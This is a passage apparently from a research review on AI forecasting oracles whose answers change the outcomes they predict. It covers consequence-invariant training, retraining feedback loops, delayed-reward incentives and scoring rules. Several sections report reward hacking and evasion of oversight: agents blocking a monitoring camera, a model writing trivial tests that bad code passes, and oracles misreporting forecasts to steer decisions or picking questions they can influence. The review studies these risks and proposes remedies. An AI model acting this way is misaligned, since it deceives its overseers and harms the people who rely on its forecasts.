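where "do" marks the publication as an action imposed from outside, so the Predictor doesn't treat it as evidence that the bank is weak. The user can ask the same about publishing 5%, or nothing. Separate code then decides what to release, including when more than one forecast would come true if published. It withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm too much.

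*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an earlier version of the design, which borrowed the counterfactual oracle's idea without hiding any answers. The user would ask what will happen, assuming the answer has no influence. But this assumption may contradict the data. A conditional probability divides one probability by another, and if the assumption has no chance of being true, the division is zero by zero and any answer fits. A counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because the assumption is true 1% of the time.

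The Predictor can answer a ten-year question without a label from 2036. It has to infer from past data how reactors get built and how investors respond to delays, and the design assumes that the same causes will operate in the future. This avoids the ten-year wait, but scores on ten-year forecasts never correct the Predictor that made them.

### Why accuracy alone isn't enough

Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show what consequence-invariance might add. In a slightly simplified version, a marker moves up or down a number line one step at a time. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be upward, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in this range is perfectly accurate, so a Predictor could steer the marker to +10 by publishing 75% whenever it is below +10 and 25% whenever it is above.

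The formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this out. It requires the Predictor to treat futures alike if the prior can't tell them apart, and here up and down are mirror images. So if q(z) is the published chance of an upward step from position z,

q(z) = 1 − q(−z)

A Predictor that publishes 75% at +4 has to publish 25% at −4, so it can't pull the marker towards +10 from both places. But it could still pull the marker towards zero from both sides, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues have not analysed. They require only the training process to be symmetric, because a half-trained Predictor almost certainly won't be.

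### The safety bound

The remaining worry is that training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if using it, even with the check on harmful answers, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They prove that at every step t of training,

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C × R

where νₜ(dangerous) is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t. To define R, imagine sorting randomly initialized Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band, and C is the most that training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

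The proof takes only a few lines, because the assumptions do most of the work:

1. Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band, so R is tiny.
2. Training doesn't favour them much over others with the same loss, so C is small.
3. Training never produces a kind of Predictor that had no chance of arising at the start.
4. Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the answers towards harm.

The argument for the first assumption is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only illustrative. Errors with a common cause could be far more likely to occur together.

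The second assumption is harder to accept. The argument for it is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, but a random network that happens to predict well may work quite differently from a trained one. If training tends to produce networks that plan, C could be large enough to cancel out a tiny R. Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

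The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as when the Predictor, for lack of data, forecasts that a sound bank will fail and the forecast starts a run.

### Does retraining bring the loop back?

Suppose a Predictor trained in 2026 publishes a warning about a bank, which makes depositors panic, and the bank fails. In 2027 the developers train a new version on data that include the failure. The first version gained nothing from the failure, but its warning changed the data that the second version learns from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop.

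Bengio and colleagues reply that the current version of the AI trains on a fixed dataset, so it gets no reward for influencing future data. They also treat published forecasts as actions with effects, so a later version could work out that a published warning caused the failure it predicted.

The first part of the reply concerns motive, but a feedback loop doesn't need one. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses what happens when developers repeatedly fit a model to outcomes that its predecessor influenced. If fₜ is the current forecast and the average outcome is αf* + βfₜ, the next model will forecast

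fₜ₊₁ = αf* + βfₜ

The first term is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the forecast, and β is the strength of the feedback. Armstrong and O'Rourke's companies fit this formula, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.6. Take the company that would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If the first oracle publishes 6, the profit is 7.8. An oracle retrained on that result publishes 7.8, and the profit becomes 8.88, then 9.53. The process settles at

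αf*/(1 − β) = 4.2/0.4 = 10.5

From then on, the forecasts are exactly right, and the company makes 75% more than it would have made without them. Retraining has produced a self-fulfilling forecast even though no version of the oracle gained anything by influencing profits.

The sequence converges only if β is between −1 and 1. At β = 1 there is no stable forecast, and each retraining raises the forecast by 4.2. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarizes similar results for a broader class of models. Retraining converges when the model's influence is weak enough, but it can diverge if any one of the proof's assumptions fails.

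Hardt shows that a penalty on large forecasts can make them settle even when feedback is strong. If the penalty has weight δ, the forecasts settle at αf*/(1 + δ − β) whenever β is positive and less than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the company's forecast settles at 3. Every other company's forecast shrinks in proportion, so the forecasts still rank the companies correctly despite being wrong. A correct ranking is enough for recommending videos, but an oracle's probabilities have to be accurate. The ranking can also fail if forecasts affect some outcomes more than others, as they surely affect banks more than comets.

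A developer can also measure the feedback. In the example, the forecast rose by 1.8 and then by 1.08, so β = 1.08/1.8 = 0.6. But this works only if nothing else changes between training runs, which is unrealistic for world events.

The second part of the reply, that a later Predictor could separate a warning's effect from the bank's weakness, is more promising. Hardt's models only fit the latest outcomes, while the Predictor is supposed to learn causes. To learn them, it needs records of similar banks that got different forecasts, or no forecast. If every weak bank gets a warning and no sound bank does, the Predictor can't tell from the records which failures the warnings caused. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a general trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

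Bengio and colleagues suggest running small tests in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Combining these tests with randomly hiding some answers might work better than using either design alone, because the hidden answers would provide a comparison group.

The training text raises a similar problem because people will write about the oracle's predictions. Hardt's results are fairly reassuring. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh text that the model hasn't influenced, and the rest comes from the latest model, about 35% of the first model's error remains after ten rounds, and the error keeps shrinking. But if most people who write about fusion have read the oracle's forecasts, it may be hard to find text that the forecasts haven't influenced.

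### What remains unproved

Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that labels sources should achieve, but they haven't built it or given an algorithm for it. Some records will be hard to classify. An official unemployment figure, for example, is partly a measurement and partly a statement by the agency that estimated it. The labeller is supposed to treat doubtful records as statements, so most of the Predictor's information about economics would come from statements.

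The rest of the system is also unfinished. LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, still describes the system on its *Research* page as something it is building towards. The Predictor isn't meant to start from an existing language model, so its developers can't assume it will inherit the forecasting skill of current systems. The arguments for its accuracy apply in the limit of enough data and computing power, and don't establish how much is enough. Bengio and colleagues leave open exactly how the practical rule against rewarding consequences relates to the formal symmetry.

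When nobody can check the answer to a question, the Predictor's answer depends entirely on its prior and its dataset. Suppose most economists in the records say that a higher minimum wage would raise unemployment. They might say so because it is true, or because they all learned the same theory. An ideal Predictor would weigh both explanations, which is better than copying the economists' answer. But if the other records fit both explanations equally well, the Predictor can only favor one based on its prior. The government would get an honest account of what the dataset supports, but no later outcome would show whether the advice was right.

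## Does delayed reward give an oracle reason to influence outcomes?

Hidden answers and consequence-invariant training both give up feedback so that an oracle never earns reward for influencing outcomes. Losing that feedback is worthwhile only if delayed reward would otherwise lead an oracle to influence them.

The argument that delayed reward gives an oracle reason to influence outcomes has three steps. Suppose an oracle says in 2026 that fusion power by 2036 is unlikely, and its developer will score the answer when the question resolves. First, the score depends on what happens to fusion in the meantime, whereas an expert's grade given the same afternoon would not. Second, the oracle has many chances over those ten years to affect what happens. Investors may ask it in 2029 whether to fund a reactor, and a government may ask in 2032 how to license one. Discouraging answers to both would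 help the 2026 forecast come true. Third, if training adds up the oracle's rewards over the whole period, it favours any system that earns a high total, including one that plans for results years away.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, discusses that last step using the example of training on month-long episodes, where an episode is the period over which training adds up reward. A reward-seeking model would then have an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process if it would pay off within the month. Training would penalize a model for giving up reward within the month to gain something later. The study still suggests, as an intuition rather than a finding, that long episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

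### What the oracle could gain

An honest forecast of an even-odds event has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the oracle can raise the event's chance to 95%, and forecasts 95%, the loss falls to 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. In general, raising the chance from 50% to q saves

0.25 − q(1 − q) = (q − 0.5)²

A strong push reduces the oracle's expected penalty by 0.2025, but a weak one that raises the chance from 50% to 60% reduces it by only 0.01. The average reduction would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 400 such questions. Small pushes help more when one outcome is already likely. Lowering a 20% chance to 10% reduces the expected penalty by 0.07, so an oracle with little influence gains most by making likely outcomes even more likely.

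An oracle can also improve its average score by choosing which questions to answer, without changing any event. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose chance lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know the exact chance. With an average of 0.16, the forecaster should skip every question with a chance between 20% and 80%.

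When an event has even odds and the oracle can't affect it, the expected penalty for forecasting it is 0.25, so the oracle does better to skip the question. If the oracle can push the probability to 95%, the expected penalty falls to 0.0475 and the question becomes worth answering. An oracle with any say over which questions it answers therefore does best, among uncertain questions, to favour those whose outcomes it can affect. The same applies to how a question is worded. If a user asks for a forecast about fusion without specifying the details, the oracle could predict whether a station will be selling electricity by 2036, or whether a minister will mention fusion delays by March, which its own briefings to the minister might bring about.

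Near-certain events are more attractive still, since forecasting a comet with a 99% chance of appearing gives an expected Brier loss of only 0.0099. Scoring the oracle relative to a crowd removes that attraction, because the crowd will also forecast 99%. But it makes influence more valuable, because the oracle can then gain by making the crowd wrong, whereas under the plain Brier score it gains by making the world predictable. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 10% chance, and the oracle forecasts 95% and pushes the true chance to match. The crowd's expected loss is 0.77, so the oracle beats it by about 0.72.

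An oracle that favours questions it could affect, without steering their outcomes, neglects other questions that people need answered. Steering outcomes does a different kind of damage because it changes events. For example, the oracle may stop a reactor from being built.

### When the incentive is real

The incentive exists only if the reward depends on something that happens after the answer, and the system can change that thing through its answer or in some other way. Whether it is worth acting on may also depend on how heavily training discounts later rewards. This is the value today of pushing an even-odds event to 95%:

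| Training questions | No discounting | Reward loses 10% of its value a year | Reward loses half its value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled past questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live questions, reward after 30 days | 0.2025 | 0.201 | 0.191 |
| Live questions, reward after ten years | 0.2025 | 0.071 | 0.0002 |

As with any pastcasting, an oracle gains nothing by trying to influence the outcome of a question that is already settled. If the question resolves in thirty days, the oracle has enough time to cause a bank run but probably not to stop a reactor. Ten years is long enough for both, but discounting the delayed reward makes the gain from influencing the outcome smaller.

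Discounting doesn't remove the incentive if influencing the outcome loses the oracle no reward, because it shrinks the reward for honest accuracy by the same factor. Discounting matters when the oracle must give up reward now to influence a later outcome. Suppose the oracle can steer an event only by giving a worse answer to another question today, which lowers its reward by 0.1. With a 10% annual discount, steering is worthwhile for the 30-day question but not for the ten-year one.

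Heavy discounting has its own costs. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on a question that could resolve Yes early but could resolve No only after about five years, who wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then" (Foretell was the forecasting site). Discounting distorts forecasts on every question of this kind. Suppose fusion has a 30% chance of arriving by 2036, and a Yes would come after five years and a No after ten. If w₁ and w₀ are the discounted weights on a Yes and a No, the best report is

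pw₁ / [pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀]

With a 10% annual discount, the weights are 0.59 and 0.35, and the oracle does best by reporting 42% instead of 30%. Sempere and Lawsen found a similar flaw in the scoring rule of the website Good Judgment Open, which gave extra weight to questions that resolved early. In their example, a forecaster who believed the chance was 10% did best by reporting 74%.

How the developer assigns credit matters as much as the wait. If each answer earns reward only from its own question, an answer that discourages investors in 2029 gains nothing from the 2026 forecast. It gains only if the developer adds the scores together. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe how an oracle optimizing such a total might seek a rapid stream of easy questions to maximize total accuracy, or try to avoid being asked anything to minimize total error. Either way, it might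 sacrifice accuracy now to influence what people ask later.

But a longer horizon doesn't always make influence more attractive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) separates three effects of a longer horizon. Two of them are that it makes more kinds of influence possible and gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss of reward. In the paper's example, a recommender system loses 100 points the first time it shows a user conspiracy theories, but gains 100 each time after that because the user has come to like them. It breaks even over two steps and comes out 100 points ahead over three.

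The third effect, by contrast, is a reason to use a longer horizon. Clickbait raises engagement today but erodes users' trust in the recommender, so only a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. Similarly, an oracle that got attention with alarming forecasts might lose its users within a few years, too late to affect a 30-day reward.

### Traders who move the outcome

The clearest evidence that people act on this incentive comes from betting. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. Someone who held the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin just before the deadline to push the price above or below its starting level. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow in the last ten seconds before the deadline jumped by about 50% on Binance, the largest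 cryptocurrency exchange.

Dai and colleagues classified a five-minute period as manipulated if its late trading was among the most unusual 10%. When traders pushed against a side that the market gave a 90% to 100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. The researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the rest.

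The manipulation is inferred from trading patterns and profits, since nobody can observe a trader's intent. Late news could also overturn a near-certain result, but it wouldn't explain why prices partly reversed within ten seconds. A rule change in August gives stronger evidence. Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price. The average soon covered the final minute, so pushing the price for ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. In the 79 days before the change, 921 suspected accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In the next 79 days, they made $8,000.

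The study also suggests that longer waits aren't always more dangerous. Manipulation was largely absent from Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract. Over fifteen minutes, the price usually moves further from the threshold that determines the result than it does over a shorter period, so a push of a given size changes the result less often. A ten-year wait gives an oracle more ways to intervene, but it also gives others more time to undo the effect.

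Other markets settle on numbers that are easier to influence. In June 2026, traders on the betting site Kalshi gave the singer Malcolm Todd about a 2.5% chance of topping Spotify's American chart. According to the security company Castle, one of Todd's songs reached first place and Kalshi settled the market. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has shown that a bettor paid for the streams.

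These cases show that a financial stake in an outcome can lead people to change it, even when the betting market is tiny compared with the market they have to move. They are weaker evidence about oracles. The traders already wanted money and could buy Bitcoin, while an oracle would have to learn the strategy in training and carry it out through its answers. Traders also profit most from surprises, and an oracle would likewise score best on surprises under a relative score, but not under a plain one. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* gives a human example of the opposite incentive, in which states imposed permanent surnames partly because they made people easier to count, tax and conscript.

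### Hidden incentives in learning systems

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether simple learning systems learn to improve their scores by changing their own future data. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the system doesn't learn to act on it.

In one test, an agent plays repeatedly against its own previous move, with these rewards:

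| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now, but it lowers the next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the discount so that future rewards counted for nothing. An agent trained this way should always defect, although always cooperating would earn more in the long run. Cooperation is therefore the failure, because it means the agent has learned to improve its own future situation.

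Ordinary gradient training almost never failed. Failures became common when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards, but a copy that had cooperated earlier was earning more, so the selection step was more likely to duplicate it.

Even without selection, Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in those three. An agent that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are high, so cooperation can look better than it is.

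The researchers also built a simulated news recommender whose suggestions changed what users liked and which users stayed. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner and changed its users faster. It also caused more change than an ordinarily trained recommender at the same accuracy, but only once accuracy passed 60%.

A developer might run several versions of an oracle on live questions and keep the one with the best record. Even if every version learned only from immediate rewards, the developer might be selecting the one that influenced events most. Consequence-invariant training therefore forbids this kind of selection.

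Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show the effect of the planning horizon more directly. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both. An agent that optimized one step at a time, guided by an overseer's approval, pushed in one box as intended.

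Another of their experiments resembles the case of an oracle that words its own questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. When the reward for the code no longer counted towards the test-writing step, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on thorough tests that the model hadn't written.

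No one appears to have directly tested whether delayed reward leads language-model forecasters to influence outcomes. A test would require training them on live or simulated questions, some of which they could affect, and checking whether they began to favour those questions or change their outcomes. Comparing 30-day and one-year rewards in a simulated economy could also show whether the length of the wait matters.

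### Reasons for doubt

An oracle that can only answer questions has few ways to steer events, and most of its answers will have little effect. Arun worries about forecasts that affect their own outcomes, but still thinks it would be quite hard to shape the world deliberately by answering the same forecasting question repeatedly. The risk is greater if the system also acts between forecasts. Restricting it to forecasts would reduce the risk but could make it much less useful.

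Training may also never teach a model to influence outcomes. In the group method described earlier, a model makes perhaps eight attempts at a question, but only one outcome occurs. If the developer publishes one attempt and it changes the event, the developer still scores all eight against the changed event, so the published attempt earns no more than an identical unpublished one. Training still favours forecasts that match the outcome, so self-fulfilling forecasts can spread, but it gives no extra credit for causing the outcome. Selection between whole versions of a model could give that credit, as it did for Krueger and colleagues. Ten-year rewards would also arrive too rarely to teach a model that slightly influencing events increases its reward.

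Rubi and Johannes add that honest reporting is the simpler strategy. An oracle has to estimate the probability anyway, and working out how to exploit its influence takes extra calculation that earns no reward on past questions. They think it is at least plausible that many training methods produce a myopic oracle by default, and a commenter on their post finds this obvious. But Rubi and Johannes point out that training on past questions doesn't push towards myopia either. Two oracles could perform equally well on settled questions even if only one would later try to make its old forecasts come true. They know of no way to guarantee myopia or test for it.

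Given these doubts, delay alone shouldn't cause much concern about a system that only answers questions and earns a separate score for each. The danger is greater with a forecasting agent that can also send messages or spend money, if its developer adds up its rewards or keeps whichever version has the best live record. Such an agent could cause trouble even with a one-month reward window, long before anyone scored a ten-year forecast.

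### Remedies

A developer can stop an oracle from favouring certain questions by having someone else choose and word them. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring forecasters to answer every question, or using the crowd's median forecast for any question they skip, so that skipping no longer improves their average score. The oracle may still be able to influence the outcome of an assigned question. Users also choose their questions partly in response to earlier answers, so the oracle would keep some indirect influence over what they ask.

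Short reward windows reduce an oracle's incentive to steer outcomes. If an answer's reward depends only on the next 30 days, the oracle gains nothing from a plan that takes five years. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for their method, showing that an agent choosing an action has an incentive to control its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. The proof concerns what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out a model that acquired long-term goals in some other way.

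Rewarding an agent over a short window doesn't guarantee that it will ignore later rewards. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future rewards to zero, and some of their agents still learned to invest in the future. Moving the agents between separate copies of the environment reduced the problem, because an agent that improved its surroundings left the benefit to the next one. This brought the bad behaviour close to normal levels in the simple tests, but it didn't work well in the news recommender. It would also be hard to use for forecasting world events, because there are no copies of the world to move the oracle between.

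Short windows also don't prevent fast influence, such as setting off a bank run within the month. They exclude long-range questions unless the developer scores each forecast against a later one, as Arun proposes. Rubi and Johannes also mention chaining short forecasts, but warn against rewarding an oracle for how good its unresolved forecasts currently look. It could then raise its reward immediately by changing people's expectations, however short the window was.

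The most direct remedy is to exclude questions whose outcomes the oracle could influence from any training that uses live outcomes. Castle's account of betting markets suggests looking for a close result, a fixed deadline, and a number that users generate, such as streams or votes. Developers can revise some of these questions instead, as Polymarket did by averaging the price. They could also wait for corrections before scoring, in which case Malcolm Todd's song would have counted as fourth.

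It is harder to tell which questions are safe to train on when an oracle is widely trusted. Its advice might affect interest rates, elections and the funding of reactors, and its influence would grow with its reputation, so a question that was safe one year might not be the next. Excluding every question whose outcome the oracle might influence would remove most policy questions from live training. The developer could still train on past policy decisions whose outcomes are already known.

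## Can an oracle be scored fairly when its answer changes the outcome?

An oracle's answer can change the outcome in two ways. A published forecast can influence the event it predicts, and policy advice can determine which policy a government tries, and therefore which forecasts anyone can check. In either case, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that an honest answer gets the best score.

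### When a forecast moves its own event

Suppose a charity has to raise a fixed sum by Christmas, and donors give more to an appeal that looks likely to succeed. If the oracle publishes the probability r, the appeal succeeds with probability

f(r) = 0.4 + 0.4r

Publishing a forecast of 0% leaves the appeal with a 40% chance of success, and publishing 100% raises that chance to 80%. A fixed point is a forecast r that is still correct after people have read it, so f(r) = r, where f(r) is the appeal's chance of success once r is published. The only fixed point here is 2/3, so an honest oracle that understood its own influence would report 67%.

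The Brier score favours a different answer. The expected loss is

(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)) = 0.2 + 0.2(1 − r)²

which is lowest when r is 100%:

| Published forecast | Chance of success once published | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.208 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The oracle gets its best score by announcing that success is certain, even though the appeal then fails one time in five. Exaggerating adds 0.04 to the loss for inaccuracy but reduces the loss from uncertainty from 0.222 to 0.16. The alarming forecast in the earlier bank example was accurate once published, but this one is not.

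This isn't a quirk of the example. When the best report under the Brier score lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it satisfies

r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − ½)

where f′(r) is how far the true chance moves for each point the forecast moves. The best report is therefore honest only if it happens to be 50% or if small changes to it would have no effect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove a similar result for all smooth, strictly proper rules. If someone draws the relationship f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that the best report is a fixed point is zero, again leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

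If the true chance never moves by more than L points for each point of forecast, the report with the best expected Brier score differs from the resulting true chance by at most L/2. If L is below 1, that report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the fixed point. With L = 0.4, these limits are 20 and 33 percentage points, and the errors in the charity appeal example reach both. With L = 0.1, they are only 5 and 5.6 points. The distortion is therefore small for most questions, because a single forecast has little effect on them, but it matters most for the questions on which people listen to the oracle most.

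### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

The log score narrows the gap between the oracle's report and the actual success rate because it penalizes false certainty so heavily. With this score, the oracle's best report on the appeal is about 82%, and the appeal then succeeds about 73% of the time, so the gap is nine points instead of 20.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a developer who knows a limit on the oracle's influence can design a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as desired. However, the rule penalizes errors much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the gap on the charity appeal to one point, their kind of rule would penalize an error about 800 times as heavily when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%. A model trained on that rule might learn very little about events with a 50% chance. They prove that every rule with such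 a guarantee has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every relationship f with a given limit on influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart. The simulated forecasts often had a lot of influence, so we can't infer from this how large a real oracle's errors would be.

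Even a rule that ensured honesty wouldn't ensure a good outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Of these honest answers, 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, although the difference matters to depositors. If the AI isn't limited to honest answers, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain, and a run then happens about 95% of the time.

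### Which training methods end at a fixed point

Training may not find the best-scoring report described above. If each update treats the outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it, training tends to end at a fixed point. The repeated retraining described earlier reaches one when the feedback is weak enough. For appeals like the charity's, a first forecast of 50% would become 60%, then 64%, and settle at 67%.

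Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, favours forecasts of 100% if the developer publishes many different forecasts and scores each one against the result that followed it. This is because forecasts of 100% earn the best average score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that standard policy-gradient methods, which make high-scoring answers more likely, have this problem. Selecting between whole training runs by their total score also has it.

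The group method avoids this if the developer publishes only one of the eight attempts, because the published attempt then earns no extra credit for its influence. On the charity appeal, this version pushes forecasts towards 67%. The protection would disappear if the developer published each of the eight attempts to a different audience and scored it against that audience's behaviour.

The oracle's forecast is honest at any fixed point that training reaches this way, but which fixed point it reaches is arbitrary. In the bank example, retraining moves any forecast below 60% to 10% and any forecast above 60% to 90%, so whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the oracle's first guess.

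### When advice decides what is tried

Some forecasts have no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. Any forecast above 70% triggers the care and turns out too high, while any other forecast turns out too low. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.13, whereas any forecast that triggers the care has an expected loss above 0.41. The forecaster therefore scores best with a forecast that leaves these patients without the care that would save most of them.

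The natural solution is to ask for two forecasts, one of what happens with the extra care and one of what happens without it. The hospital's response can't change the correct answer to either, because each forecast already specifies the response. But the hospital can check only the forecast for the option it chooses, and it bases that choice on the forecasts.

A government choosing between two policies has the same problem. Suppose policy A would succeed 60% of the time and policy B 10% of the time. The government tries whichever policy has the higher forecast and scores the oracle only on that one:

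| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Policy tried | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 0.24 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 0.09 |

The oracle scores better by giving A a falsely low forecast, because the decision-maker then chooses B, whose failure is easier to predict. Nobody ever finds out that the forecast for A was false, and the forecast for B was honest, so the oracle's record looks excellent. As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule fixes this for a single forecaster when the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can be written without specifying which ones are good.

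Scoring the oracle relative to earlier forecasts gives it a different incentive to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers looks likelier to finish a project on time. The market's forecasts are 60% for the first and 80% for the second. An expert believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. If she reports them, the manager hires the second developer, and she earns nothing because she agreed with the market's forecast for that developer. If she falsely reports that the second developer has almost no chance, the manager hires the first, and she gets paid for correcting the forecast for the first.

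### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by making the decision partly random. The government gives every policy some chance of being tried, and divides the score on the policy it tries by the chance it had of trying it. If it tries the better-looking policy 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, it multiplies the score on the unlikely policy by 100. The expected total is then

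0.99 × (loss on A)/0.99 + 0.01 × (loss on B)/0.01 = loss on A + loss on B

The chances of choosing A or B cancel out, so both forecasts count equally and the oracle gains nothing by changing the decision. Honest forecasts have an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Forecasting 5% for A raises the expected loss to 0.63, even though the government will then usually try B.

Chen and colleagues also prove that an oracle has a strict reason to be honest about every option only if each one has some chance of being tried. Two oracles that disagree only about an option with no chance of being tried will expect the same scores from the same reports, so the scoring rule can't give both of them a strict reason to state their own beliefs.

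In this example, trying B 1% of the time lowers the average success rate by only half a percentage point. But a government can't responsibly give a 1% chance to a policy that might cause a famine. It also has to obey the random draw when the draw goes against the advice, and everyone has to believe that it will.

The noise is a bigger problem for training. Most of the time B isn't tried and contributes nothing to the score. One time in a hundred it contributes 100 times its usual loss, for a total of 81 if B unexpectedly succeeds. In this example, the developer needs nearly 100 times as many decisions to measure the oracle's average loss as precisely as it could by observing both policies every time. Making the random choice rarer makes this worse, and Chen and colleagues show that the largest possible payment grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. Needing so many decisions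 might be acceptable for a website that chooses between page designs thousands of times a day, but a country that reviews its minimum wage every year would try the less promising option only about once a century.

A developer could avoid randomizing the main decision by scoring the oracle on something observable for every option, including the options not chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) develops this approach. A government, for example, might run small pilots of both policies and ask the oracle to predict their results. The score then doesn't depend on the national decision, but the oracle learns to predict pilots, which may turn out differently from national policies.

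### Rewarding success

The developer could instead score the oracle by the negative of its Brier loss, plus one point if the policy succeeds. Chandak and colleagues started from the same score, except that their extra point was for a right answer rather than a successful policy. An honest forecast again gives the highest expected score, which is p², where p is the policy's chance of success. The oracle can now expect 0.36 from an honest forecast that leads to A and only 0.01 from one that leads to B, so it does best by recommending A and reporting A's true chance of success.

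Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, roughly speaking, every rule that rewards the best recommendation gives or sells the adviser shares in the project. Such a rule can also reward an honest estimate of the project's expected value, but no further detail about what might happen. A government might want to know a policy's average result and also whether it has a 1% chance of disaster. Rewarding the adviser for accuracy about the disaster as well would again give it a reason to recommend policies whose results are easy to predict.

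The more serious drawback is that the oracle now has a stake in the outcome, which removes much of the appeal of a disinterested oracle. The developer has to define success correctly, and an oracle that could influence how the government measured success would have a reason to do so.

### Making oracles compete

Hudson keeps the oracles disinterested by using at least two of them and rewarding each for being more accurate than the others. Each oracle's score is

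its own accuracy score − the average accuracy score of the others

so the scores always add up to zero. With two oracles and the Brier score, the first oracle's expected score is

(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two forecasts for the policy that the government tries, and p is its true chance of success. The uncertainty term p(1 − p) has disappeared because both oracles suffer it equally. An oracle no longer gains by steering the government towards a predictable policy.

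The government also needs a way to combine conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each policy and picks the policy that then looks best. Suppose both oracles falsely say 5% for A, so the government would try B. Each would score zero. If one switches to an honest 60%, the government tries A, and that oracle scores 0.55², or about 0.30, while the other loses the same amount. An oracle would also lose by overstating B's chances. If it says 90%, the government tries B, and the honest oracle wins by 0.64.

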